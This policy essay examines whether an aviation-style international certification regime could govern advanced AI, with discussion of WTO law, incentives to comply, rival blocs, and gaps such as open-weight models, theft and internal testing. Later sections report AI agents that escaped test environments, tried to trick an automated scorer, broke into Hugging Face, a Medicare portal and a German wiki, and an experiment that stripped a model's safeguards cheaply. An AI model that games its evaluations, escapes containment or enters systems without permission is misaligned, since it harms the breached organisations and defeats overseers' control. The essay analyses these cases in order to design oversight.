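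The two WTO disputes they cite for this test should make excluding states more cautious, because the restricting state lost at least part of its case in both. South Korea had made shops sell imported beef separately, to stop them from passing it off as domestic. In a ruling adopted in 2001, the WTO's Appellate Body found that Korea could have used ordinary inspections and penalties instead. In 2005 it accepted that the United States needed its ban on online gambling to protect public morals, but found that the country hadn't shown it applied the ban equally to domestic companies taking remote bets on horse races. An AI ban would face similar objections if the excluding state could have tested the foreign model itself, or if it was lenient towards its own developers.

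A dispute over shrimp is even more relevant because it involved certifying countries. The United States certified countries whose fishing rules protected sea turtles, and banned shrimp from the others. In 1998 the Appellate Body ruled against the way the United States applied the scheme. One reason was that the ban covered shrimp from uncertified countries even if the boats had used the same turtle-safe equipment as American ones. The United States then began to accept such shipments, and to certify countries whose programmes were different from its own but comparably effective. In 2001 the Appellate Body upheld the revised scheme.

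This suggests that jurisdictional certification could be lawful, but that a blanket ban on an uncertified country's models is risky. States could reduce the risk by admitting models that pass their own tests, much as the EU exempts Angola's TAAG from its ban on Angolan airlines, but they would lose some influence over the developer's government. Or they could defend a ban by arguing that testing a finished model can't replace supervision, because tests miss poor security and unreleased models.

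IAIO standards would help only if they counted as international. In a 2012 case about dolphin-safe tuna labels, the Appellate Body ruled that a standard wasn't international because countries could join the body that set it only by invitation. Standards from an IAIO that admitted only friendly democracies would have the same problem. The agreement on technical barriers also covers only goods, so it wouldn't protect a ban on a model sold as an online service. It might not protect the ban on the steel bracket either, because using AI to design the bracket leaves no trace in the product.

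The security exception looks broader because it lets a state do what "it considers necessary", but it applies only in listed circumstances, such as arms supplies or an emergency in international relations. In 2019 a panel in a dispute between Ukraine and Russia ruled that it could examine whether such an emergency existed. The United States rejects that view and says each state decides for itself. A state would have a weak case for calling another country's shortage of AI inspectors an emergency, but it might have a strong one if a model that could help people build weapons were released.

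A ban on uncertified AI services, and on products that run uncertified models, would have a reasonable chance of surviving a WTO challenge if any country could join the IAIO and developers could submit individual models for testing. A ban on ordinary goods designed with uncertified AI would probably fail the necessity test, because it would restrict a great deal of trade and customs officers couldn't enforce it reliably. Even so, a large state might ignore the result. The Appellate Body has lacked the members to hear appeals since December 2019, so a state that loses before a panel can file an appeal that nobody will decide. Some members, including the EU and China, have agreed to use arbitration instead, but the United States hasn't joined them.

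## Does AI give states aviation's reasons to comply?

Even a lawful ban on uncertified AI will change a government's behaviour only if that government has something to lose from exclusion. In aviation, governments also have reasons to follow common rules even without the threat of a ban. Aircraft have to work with foreign airports and controllers, and every state wants landing rights for its own airlines. A crash can kill citizens of any country, and passengers won't board aircraft they distrust. Most of these reasons are weaker for AI, though shared danger could eventually matter more for AI than for aviation.

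### Aviation's four incentives

Technical compatibility was the easiest thing to agree on in 1944, since an airliner whose radio can't reach foreign controllers is useless on that route. Fiorello La Guardia, the mayor of New York and an American delegate, joked to reporters that "everybody is against bad weather", according to Regroup Playbook. AI companies don't need such an agreement to reach foreign customers. A user in Nairobi can query a model in California whether or not the two governments have discussed AI. *Position* (2026), a paper on technical standards, finds that AI regimes have similar goals but incompatible ways of carrying them out, and proposes common machine-readable descriptions of AI risk. That would save companies money, but a developer can already deal with incompatible paperwork by filling in another form, so it isn't a barrier in the way the wrong radio is for an aircraft.

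Reciprocity is also weaker in AI than in aviation. An international flight needs the consent of the states at both ends, and both usually have airlines that want to fly the route. Trade in advanced AI runs mostly one way. Kenya buys American models and sells Americans hardly any AI, so it has little to gain from access to the American AI market. If it shut out an American developer, Kenyan businesses would lose a useful tool.

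Shared exposure to danger might be a stronger incentive in AI than in aviation. Trager and colleagues point out that somebody could use AI to design a pathogen in one country and release it in another, and a pathogen can spread in a way that a plane crash can't. But governments don't agree about the dangers of AI in the way they agree that planes crash. In *The Early Death of International AI Governance*, Leicht cites their response to the AI diffusion framework, a short-lived American plan for rationing chips. He argues that if foreign ministries had understood how much computing power would matter, India would have fought its place in the middle tier and the EU would have objected to having its members split between tiers. India and the EU did little. Leicht's inference is plausible but not certain, because the plan appeared a week before a change of president and some governments may have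 decided to wait.

Accidents may be producing agreement on AI oversight that arguments have not. In October 2026, after models had escaped from poorly isolated tests and broken into outside systems, about 400 scientists from 34 countries called for an international body to set containment standards for AI with advanced hacking abilities, according to Report's *Scientists call for international body to oversee advanced AI* (2026).

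The last incentive is trust. Hassan Shahidi, who heads the Flight Safety Foundation, told The Straits Times that society is more willing to adopt a technology when people are confident that somebody is managing its risks. Customers have adopted AI quickly without much of that assurance. Anthropic's revenue rose from $1.16 billion in the first half of 2025 to $16.29 billion in the first half of 2026, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO prospectus* (2026). Passengers also have a personal stake in an airline's safety that AI users often lack. Someone who uses a chatbot to write code isn't much less safe if the same model can help a stranger attack a water company. Customers who lose trust may therefore punish a developer for unreliable answers but do little about its most dangerous products.

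ICAO's record suggests how much these incentives matter. The chapter on ICAO in Microsoft's collection of essays attributes its success partly to its members' shared interest in safety and the free movement of aircraft. On carbon emissions, where their interests differ, ICAO has done less well. China and Russia stayed out of the voluntary first phase of its carbon-offsetting scheme, arguing that the targets would penalize developing countries, and said they would join when the scheme becomes mandatory in 2027. The EU, which wanted faster progress, has threatened to apply its own emissions scheme to foreign airlines again. ICAO handles both subjects, so its design can't explain the difference.

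### Why states might refuse

Leicht makes the best case that no large AI power would want an international regime. The United States is home to most frontier developers and controls much of the supply of chips. It could regulate those developers through its own institutions. It has no AI rules of its own that it wants other countries to adopt, and it wants other things from its allies, such as manufacturing, military bases and intelligence. He thinks a Chinese-led regime would fail without American support because other countries fear losing access to American chips and models. Other governments have little leverage, and Washington or Beijing may suspect that their proposals are attempts to catch up.

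Strategic rivalry can also make governments less willing to accept delays. A regulator that tests models properly will sometimes hold one back, and a government that thinks it is in a race may regard that as a defeat. President Trump rejected calls for a slowdown in September 2026 because China might overtake the United States. China complained of "fearmongering" and "vicious competition" after Anthropic's chief executive suggested both pacing AI development and slowing China's progress. Aviation safety rules don't raise this concern, because a country can't gain a decisive military advantage by neglecting the maintenance of its airliners. Lax rules can also attract business. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023) warns that states may have incentives to undercut each other's regulation, though it treats this as a reason to monitor them rather than to give up.

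Leicht's most specific objection is that foreign assessors of an AI regulator might want to know things a government could have good reason to hide, such as a model's size or how much computing power went into training it. Countries have harmonized the rules for other civilian technologies without having to share information that mattered to their security. He concludes that AI governance would be closer to disarmament than to ordinary technical cooperation. Trager and colleagues designed their firewall to meet this objection, but it also hides much of what an assessor needs to see.

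Leicht doesn't discuss ICAO, and writers who do tend to be milder. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026) uses civil aviation as a model of mandatory incident reporting, but notes that people disagree more about what an AI evaluation should measure than about an airworthiness standard. It also calls an audit before release a "moving target" because AI's abilities change so quickly. *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2026) praises aviation and shipping for combining common standards with audits and accident investigations, but concludes that AI governance can't simply copy existing institutions. Belfield makes the more political complaint that ICAO has nothing behind it like the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which supports nuclear inspections.

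These critics doubt that aviation's methods would transfer, not that states would join. *Silicon Sovereigns* (2025) does doubt that states would join, though it is criticizing a nuclear-style agency. It argues that there is no political appetite for anything so elaborate, and notes that the Global Digital Compact, which UN members adopted in 2024, didn't mention an agency. The September 2026 call for an international institution has since weakened that evidence, though the call began without American or Chinese support.

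### Why they might comply

Trager and colleagues concede that software is harder to control than physical goods, but they expect certification to become "extremely desirable" for any state with a commercial AI industry if most large markets require it. They cite a study of international treaties which found that agreements with a trade component were much more likely to achieve their economic and social aims. On this view, a government that cares about exports has a reason to comply even if it doesn't care about safety.

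Leading developers want foreign customers. Business Standard's *Anthropic to triple overseas workforce as AI demand soars beyond US* (2025) reports that nearly 80 per cent of consumer use of Anthropic's model Claude came from outside the United States. Companies would also like one set of rules. The International Chamber of Commerce has warned that differing national AI standards are already raising costs, according to Regroup Playbook. Microsoft names compatible national regulation as one of its three goals for international AI governance, and two of its employees helped write the IAIO proposal.

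Supply chains give governments another reason to cooperate, because even the United States can't supply everything its developers need. Anthropic warns in its share prospectus that most advanced chips are made in Taiwan and that future American export controls could limit the company's expansion abroad, according to IANS's *AI firm Anthropic files for Nasdaq IPO, reports $16.3 billion half-year revenue* (2026). A few countries could therefore put pressure on many others by controlling the supply of chips. AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* argues that this advantage is temporary, because Chinese companies have a strong incentive to learn to make the chips and better algorithms reduce the need for them.

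Smaller states are in a much weaker position. Gomes cites research that found public cloud regions in only 39 countries, 30 of which offered the graphics processors that AI needs. The United States had about three-quarters of the computing performance of the world's large AI clusters, and China had about 15 per cent. A government without such hardware has to rent it, use another provider's service, or download an open-weight model small enough to run on ordinary servers. If a certificate secured access to chips and cloud computing, many governments would want one. But few of these countries have developers that could train a frontier model, so the regime might attract regulators with little to regulate but not those of the United States and China, which matter most.

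The duty to notify ICAO of any differences from its standards probably does less to make states comply than Völkerrechtsblog suggests. Its more hopeful theory is that states need very little pressure, and it attributes the near-universal adoption of the standards to this duty, not to sanctions. But many states never file their differences, and India hired the inspectors it lacked only after the FAA had stopped its airlines from expanding.

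### When does compliance pay?

A simple model shows where the two sides disagree. A state complies if

$$C < eF + B$$

where *C* is the yearly cost of compliance, including delayed releases, *F* is the foreign revenue of the state's AI companies, *e* is the share of that revenue from countries that enforce certification, and *B* is every other benefit, such as safer products and easier access to chips.

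In each of two imaginary states, Portia and Magna, AI companies earn a total of $100 billion a year. Portia's companies earn $80 billion of that abroad because their home market is small, while Magna's have a huge home market and earn $20 billion abroad. Compliance costs each state $16 billion and brings $2 billion in other benefits.

| Share of foreign revenue from enforcing countries | Portia's gain from complying | Portia complies? | Magna's gain from complying | Magna complies? |
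|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | $10bn | No | $4bn | No |
| 20% | $18bn | Yes | $6bn | No |
| 40% | $34bn | Yes | $10bn | No |
| 60% | $50bn | Yes | $14bn | No |

Portia complies once the enforcing share passes 17.5 per cent, but Magna complies only once that share passes 70 per cent. The two industries are the same size and face the same costs, so the difference comes entirely from their home markets.

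Now suppose that Magna's government fears a rival and values the lead it would lose through delays at $10 billion a year. Its cost of compliance rises to $26 billion. The threshold becomes 24 ÷ 20, or 120 per cent, so trade pressure alone would not make Magna comply, even if every other country enforced certification.

A change in *B* can lower Magna's threshold. If a serious accident persuades Magna that good oversight is worth $8 billion a year instead of $2 billion, and it isn't worried about a rival, its threshold falls from 70 to 40 per cent. In a state with a large home market, the government's beliefs about the danger can matter more than threats from abroad.

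The model makes the supporters' case look stronger than it is in one respect, because a company that loses a foreign sale also saves the cost of serving the customer, so the national loss is smaller than the lost revenue. On the other hand, the companies that lose sales will complain loudly, and the government may give them more weight than the size of the loss justifies.

### Would other states really exclude a large one?

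The enforcing share is an input to the model, but each country has to decide whether to enforce. In Microsoft's collection, the political scientist Julia Morse warns that leaving enforcement to states or markets works only if they have clear incentives to punish. Governments will find it easiest to exclude the states whose products they need least. The EU could ban Pakistan's national airline with little disruption because Europeans could fly to Pakistan on other airlines. A country that shut out Magna's developers might deprive its own companies of the best AI models.

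The EU has already tried something like this with data protection. The European Commission decides whether a foreign country protects personal data adequately, and companies can send data freely to countries that pass. South Korea gave its data protection regulator more independence and stronger powers in 2020, and the Commission approved the country the next year. The United States has had a series of special arrangements instead. The EU's highest court struck down the first in 2015 and the second in 2020, and each time the Commission negotiated another. The United States accepted some new limits on surveillance in return, but it didn't have to pass a general privacy law, and it was treated better than a country that had failed the test.

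Corporate tax is a more discouraging example. Countries agreed in 2021 on a minimum rate of 15 per cent, and President Trump withdrew American support as soon as he returned to office in 2025, as IPS Journal's *Everyone involved, no one in charge* recounts. The agreement was supposed to survive this, because it let participating countries collect tax that a company's home state had failed to charge. But the United States, the world's largest economy, threatened to retaliate, and in June 2025 the G7 agreed to exempt American companies from that rule.

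### What governments and companies did in 2025 and 2026

We can't tell from Anthropic's figures whether the United States is closer to Portia or to Magna. The company looks like Portia if we count users, but the model depends on revenue, and most of Anthropic's comes from customers who pay by usage. More than half of the Fortune 500, a list of large American companies, each spend at least $100,000 a year with Anthropic, compared with more than 30 per cent of the Global 2000, a worldwide list. This suggests that its business customers are more concentrated at home than its consumers. Chinese developers may have even less foreign revenue to lose if they give their models away. The founder of Zhipu, a leading Chinese developer, argues that security comes from broad access rather than technological barriers, according to TechCentral.

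Companies have mostly been willing to adapt to European rules. When the European Commission published a voluntary code of practice for general-purpose models in July 2025, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft agreed to sign it. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused. This fits the Brussels effect, in which companies adopt EU rules to keep their European customers. Trager and colleagues give the example of the EU's privacy law, which changed the policies of Apple, Google and Microsoft and influenced regulation in at least 120 countries.

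But jurisdictional certification needs governments to comply, and the Brussels effect works mainly on companies. The American government attacked the EU's AI Act, with some success in Leicht's judgment. Bayer (2025), in *A Proposed Scheme for International Diplomacy on AI Governance*, wrote that the Act seemed to be losing support even among EU officials. In October 2026, however, the EU's technology chief, Henna Virkkunen, said that the Act was sufficient to deal with rogue AI systems. Her confidence isn't especially helpful to the IAIO, because a government that thinks its own law is enough has less reason to build an international regime.

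The White House accord of September 2026 shows what the United States was prepared to accept at home. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia committed to safety measures, but the accord is voluntary and has no formal means of enforcement. It may still improve the companies' behaviour, but a foreign assessor would have no regulator to examine and no record of penalties to review. The accord also gave the companies common commitments without making the government answerable to anyone abroad, which is roughly what one would expect from Magna.

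The United States and China have kept talking despite their rivalry. After Trump met President Xi Jinping that month, Washington announced a channel for AI incidents and a regular dialogue, with the next exchange due by November, as Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). Both governments evidently see some shared danger, but an incident channel requires much less of them than certification would, because neither has to let the other judge its regulator or delay a model. The dialogue is better evidence that they want to avoid a crisis than that they would accept common oversight.

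### One regime or several?

China has meanwhile built its own organization, the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, based in Shanghai. Twenty-nine countries signed its founding agreement in July 2026, including Russia, Indonesia, Pakistan, Kazakhstan and Laos, according to KBC (2026). Under the agreement, AI should be beneficial, safe and fair, and Xi presented the organization as an answer to the needs of the Global South. These aims are very broad, and KBC's account mentions no plan to assess national regulators. Governments with few chips presumably join for help with development.

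American executives have proposed coalitions of democracies, so two blocs are beginning to form. Regroup Playbook warns of a "new club order" in which they compete for control. But the blocs aren't closed. Kazakhstan joined the Chinese-led organization in July, and its president signed the Finnish and Norwegian call for an international institution in September. A country that buys from both sides has good reason to keep doing so.

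Certification could force such countries to choose between blocs. An American-led and a Chinese-led bloc might each require members to restrict trade with uncertified states, as in the strong version of the IAIO plan, and refuse to recognize the other's certificates. Kazakhstan could then comply with only one of them. It would probably choose based on its alliances and its supply of chips, and other governments could learn little from its certificate about the quality of its regulator. Each bloc would also have an incentive to certify its own leading state.

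Many researchers expect a looser arrangement than one regime or two sealed blocs. Carnegie Endowment (2024) reported that the search for a single institution had faded less than a year after it became fashionable, because the problems and the actors were too varied. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* describes a similar expectation of a "regime complex", meaning many overlapping institutions. The events of 2026 fit that forecast better than they fit the IAIO plan. Several groups of countries are writing principles, sharing research or exchanging incident reports, but none certifies a regulator.

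Rival blocs are more likely than a single certification regime, because the states with the most advanced developers have the least to fear from exclusion and the most reason to distrust each other's assessors. But the blocs could share a narrow set of rules. Morse suggests starting with a danger on which governments broadly agree, such as the use of AI to create biological weapons. She points out that countries have negotiated 13 agreements against particular kinds of terrorism without agreeing on a definition of terrorism. The American and Chinese blocs could keep their own certificates but accept a common test for biological risks, much as countries with very different air laws accept the same standard for a pilot's licence.

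Leicht expects even narrow agreements to come only after governments' interests change. Britain and the United States ended their naval arms race in 1922, once the British couldn't afford it and the Americans had little need for more ships. He therefore wants researchers to prepare short, modular proposals that leaders could adopt in a crisis. A full system for certifying regulators would be too large for that, but a single test or a list of required legal powers might be small enough.

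## Which AI dangers would market exclusion miss?

An unsafe airline harms foreigners mostly by flying to their countries. A government that refuses it entry immediately removes much of the danger to its own people, even if the airline's home regulator never improves. The EU kept Kyrgyz airlines out for almost twenty years while it waited for their regulator to meet its standards.

In aviation, exclusion therefore blocks the danger directly and also presses the home state to regulate better. Some of the most serious AI dangers reach people abroad even if nothing is sold to them, so closing the market doesn't block those dangers. Pressure might still reduce them, because a state that fears losing exports may supervise its developers more closely. But if the pressure fails, the excluding state is no safer from these dangers than before.

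### Open-weight models

If a developer in an uncertified state publishes the parameters of a model that can help people attack computer networks, other states can stop companies from selling or hosting it, but an attacker needs only one copy. Kembery, Bucknall and Simpson (2024), in *Position Paper*, point out that nobody can retract a model once people have downloaded it, so one country's bad decision endangers every other country indefinitely.

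Pressure on the source states would help, but less than a barrier would. Suppose five states have developers who could train such a model, and each state has a 20 per cent chance of letting one out over the next few years. If these chances are independent, the probability of at least one release is:

$$1 - 0.8^5 \approx 0.67$$

If the threat of exclusion halves the chance in four of the states but has no effect on the fifth, the probability falls only to:

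$$1 - 0.9^4 \times 0.8 \approx 0.48$$

A government worried about five unsafe airlines could simply refuse all five.

A certified state would have to test models before their developers publish them, because published models can't be recalled. Gomes objects to restricting open models more generally, since users who lose access may turn to tools that nobody monitors. He also notes that closed models aren't secure, citing an experiment in which researchers removed the safeguards of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo for less than 20 cents.

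OpenAI can repair its safeguards or close a customer's account, however, and nobody can do either for an open model that someone has downloaded. Gomes's argument is strongest for small models whose abilities are already common. It is weaker for the first open model that could substantially help someone make a biological weapon, because withholding that model would keep the ability scarce. Regulators also couldn't examine every model. Hugging Face, an American company that hosts AI models and datasets, had more than two million public models by 2025. A workable standard would require tests only for the most capable models and restrict only those that fail.

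### Stolen models

Someone who steals a closed model can run it without monitoring and doesn't have to sell anything abroad. Trager and colleagues judged in 2023 that determined states, and perhaps others, could already steal models. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up one terabyte, which fits on an ordinary portable drive. Running the stolen model takes far less computing power than training it did.

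Excluding the thief's country would therefore achieve little. The state where the developer works is the one that can prevent the theft, and it may already be certified. Certification would help only if it required good security beforehand. The IAIO proposal's sample licences include such requirements.

Developers already want to protect models that are expensive to train. But a developer bears only part of the harm a thief could do with its model, so it may spend less on security than people in other countries would like.

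### Attacks and weapons from abroad

A criminal can use a certified model to attack a foreign hospital through the hospital's own internet connection, even if the hospital's government has banned every uncertified model. If he uses the model online, the provider may notice the abuse and close his account, so pressure on the provider's home state could help. With a downloaded or stolen model, no provider can watch him.

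Good defences help wherever the attack comes from. The Australian Signals Directorate warned on 11 August that AI agents might find and exploit weaknesses in online services "at speed and scale", but added that defenders can use AI too (ASD 2026). Five weeks later, the directorate learned that an OpenAI agent had entered an Australian government portal in June.

Biological misuse is harder to contain. If someone uses AI to design a pathogen, an import ban on the model won't keep out the disease. Chemical agents don't spread from person to person, but someone could still make one far from the model's developer. The source state has to make developers check models for these abilities before release, but a frontier threshold may not cover every relevant system. Trager and colleagues cite a molecule-design system that became unexpectedly dangerous after small changes. A specialized system like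 this would probably use far less computing power than a frontier model.

A weapon also requires materials and equipment. The Australia Group, an export-control arrangement, restricts trade in chemical precursors and some biological equipment. These controls apply whichever AI model a weapon-maker has used, and they don't depend on the quality of any country's AI regulator.

### Harm before release

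A model can harm foreigners before its developer has sold it to anyone. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test escaped from their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which is also an American company. About 700 agents took part. They ran on an internal research prototype and on GPT-5.6 Sol, without the safeguards of OpenAI's public products, according to *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026). METR and Redwood Research, two AI safety groups, found that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the test's automated scorer worked so that they could trick it.

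The attack peaked between 11 and 13 July. On 17 July, the day after Hugging Face disclosed the breach, OpenAI contacted the company as a customer concerned about its data. OpenAI did not find evidence until 20 July that its own agents were responsible. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI had missed several earlier signs and that its agents had also reached other outside systems.

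The other case crossed a border. Early on 19 June, Australian time, an unreleased OpenAI model was researching medical spending when it entered a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system, and opened non-public files. OpenAI said it had found no evidence that the model saw patients' records. The developer was in the United States, and the victim was Services Australia, the government agency that runs Medicare. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reconstructs what followed from documents tabled in the Australian parliament. It took 92 days for the news to reach the prime minister's office:

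| Period in 2026 | Days | What was happening | What could have shortened it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 19 June to 12 August | 54 | OpenAI had no internal record of the breach | Monitoring tests as they ran |
| 12 August to 10 September | 29 | OpenAI had a record but hadn't told Australia | A deadline for reporting |
| 10 to 19 September | 9 | Services Australia checked the report and passed it on | A designated government contact |

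A 48-hour reporting deadline would have saved 27 days. Live monitoring could have saved up to 54, and might have stopped the agent before it opened the files. Australia probably couldn't have relied on its own defences to find the breach. OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, agreed that the breach might have gone undiscovered if the company hadn't reported it, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*.

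Banning OpenAI's products in Australia wouldn't have prevented the intrusion, because no Australian had bought the agent, which reached the portal over the internet. A certificate could have helped if it had required American officials to supervise internal tests. OpenAI found that the agents' behaviour preceding the Hugging Face attack dated back to May, so an inspector in June might have found signs of it. But the United States had no federal AI regulator to certify. If Australia had belonged to a strict IAIO, it would have had to shut out American AI, but OpenAI could still have run the same test.

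Australia obtained some changes without certification. Kwon flew to Sydney in October and apologized to a parliamentary inquiry. KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’* reports his claims that OpenAI now monitors models in real time during tests and that it had told the state of New South Wales about another hack within 48 hours. OpenAI has good reasons to keep Australia's goodwill, but a developer that did no business there might not have sent anyone.

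### If the source state doesn't want foreign markets

Pressure works poorly on a state with few foreign sales to lose. The table compares what is likely to happen on each route.

| Route | Can refusing entry block it? | If the source state wants foreign markets | If it doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open-weight release | No | It may require tests before release | New dangerous models can still spread |
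| Theft of a model | No | It may require better security at its laboratories | Security depends on the developers and on the state's own interests |
| Cyberattack | No | It may make providers watch for abuse and prosecute attackers | Victims have to rely mainly on their own defences |
| Biological or chemical misuse | No | It may make developers test for dangerous abilities | Controls on materials and public health measures have to do most of the work |
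| Training and internal testing | No | It may require isolation, monitoring and prompt reports | Accidents continue, and foreign victims may never learn the cause |

All five routes remain open in the last column. The state might still act for its own safety, since a pathogen or an escaped AI agent can hurt its citizens too. But other countries' threats to close their markets would add little to that motive.

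### What could fill the gaps?

Certification would do more if it depended on how laboratories handle unreleased models. The security rules in Trager and colleagues' sample licences are meant to keep intruders out of laboratories, and none of the licences mentions keeping a model under test away from other people's systems. A better standard would require developers to isolate risky tests, watch them live and stop a run when an agent enters a system it shouldn't. An assessor could check this with a drill in which the regulator stages a harmless escape and times how long the laboratory takes to notice. The developer wouldn't have to reveal how it trained the model. Governments might still resist such rules, which would let foreigners set conditions for research that never leaves the country.

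Cross-border incident reporting would be easier to agree on. Australia is considering a mandatory scheme, and OpenAI has said it would welcome one. Relying on voluntary reporting is risky. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI did not confirm that its agents had hijacked a German wiki until Reuters exposed the incident. Unnamed employees told Reuters that they had known about it for weeks and that executives had pressed them to keep quiet. OpenAI denied that its lawyers had pressured them.

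Governments can have reasons to delay too. A Services Australia official planned to ask OpenAI to agree not to publish anything about the Medicare breach without mutual consent. On 21 September, Prime Minister Anthony Albanese joined other leaders in asking countries to share reports of serious incidents. His office had known about the breach for two days by then, and he told the public three days later. A short delay is reasonable while officials repair a weakness, but an international scheme should set a limit. It should also establish a contact in each government to receive warnings. OpenAI sent its warning to an address for public tip-offs, where the agency's staff first saw it almost 36 hours later.

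Reports are more useful if independent investigators can investigate them. OpenAI asked METR and Redwood to study the Hugging Face attack, but only the events of 7 to 13 July. It gave them about 1,300 agent transcripts, and METR praised this as a precedent. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, had wanted OpenAI to share complete records with independent researchers (Shah, 2026, *OpenAI rogue agent cyberattack prompts Hugging Face CEO to demand transparency*). After an air crash, the country where it happened opens the inquiry. An AI agreement could similarly give the victim's country a right to the developer's records of an incident.

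Chip controls could reduce the number of developers able to train a dangerous model. They do much less about people who run an existing model, and their effect weakens as running models gets cheaper. Gomes cites Stanford's AI Index, which found that the cost of running a GPT-3.5-level system fell more than 280-fold between November 2022 and October 2024. He would build safeguards into the chips, but he acknowledges the problem of older hardware already in use.

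States could also agree to pay for harm that begins in their territory. A 1972 space convention sets a precedent by making a state that launches an object into space liable for damage it causes on the ground, even if nobody was careless. After a Soviet satellite scattered radioactive debris over northern Canada in 1978, Canada claimed about 6 million Canadian dollars and the Soviet Union eventually paid 3 million. A similar rule for AI might persuade a finance ministry to care about internal testing. But investigators can usually identify a satellite's owner more easily than the person behind a cyberattack, and no state could fully compensate the world for a pandemic. A government that doesn't care about foreign markets may also refuse to join.

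### Military systems and direct agreements

The IAIO proposal leaves out military and intelligence systems, just as the Chicago Convention leaves out military aircraft. An agent could therefore also escape from a military laboratory that no international assessor ever examines, even in a certified state with an excellent civilian regulator.

The boundary between civilian and military AI also needs a clearer definition. Trager and colleagues define civilian AI partly by who built it, but elsewhere by how people use it. If an army bought a private company's model, it would be civilian under the first test and military under the second. If use is the deciding test, a government could keep a company's riskiest research outside the certificate by putting it to military use.

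The paper gives practical reasons for starting with civilian AI. American companies invested about $47 billion in AI in 2022, while the US government invested about $3 billion. Military systems also rely on civilian technology, so civilian safety rules could improve them indirectly. Those rules may make military systems more reliable, but a military that wants a model for attacking networks is unlikely to adopt a civilian rule against such models.

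The Chicago Convention places a few duties on states that fly military aircraft. They must get permission to fly over another state, and they must write their rules for such aircraft with "due regard" for the safety of civil aviation. Under a comparable agreement for AI, governments could keep their military models secret but would have to contain them during tests and warn other states if one escaped.

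Only a direct agreement between the leading AI powers is likely to cover military systems, or a state that doesn't need foreign customers. Such an agreement is possible because these powers share some interests. Trager and colleagues observe that the permanent members of the UN Security Council all want to keep smaller groups from threatening them with advanced AI, including open models. The United States and China could each promise to stop their developers from publishing models that fail a common test for biological risks. Each could partly check the other's compliance by testing the models that appeared online. Promises about security or secret testing would be hard to check, so they would depend much more on trust.
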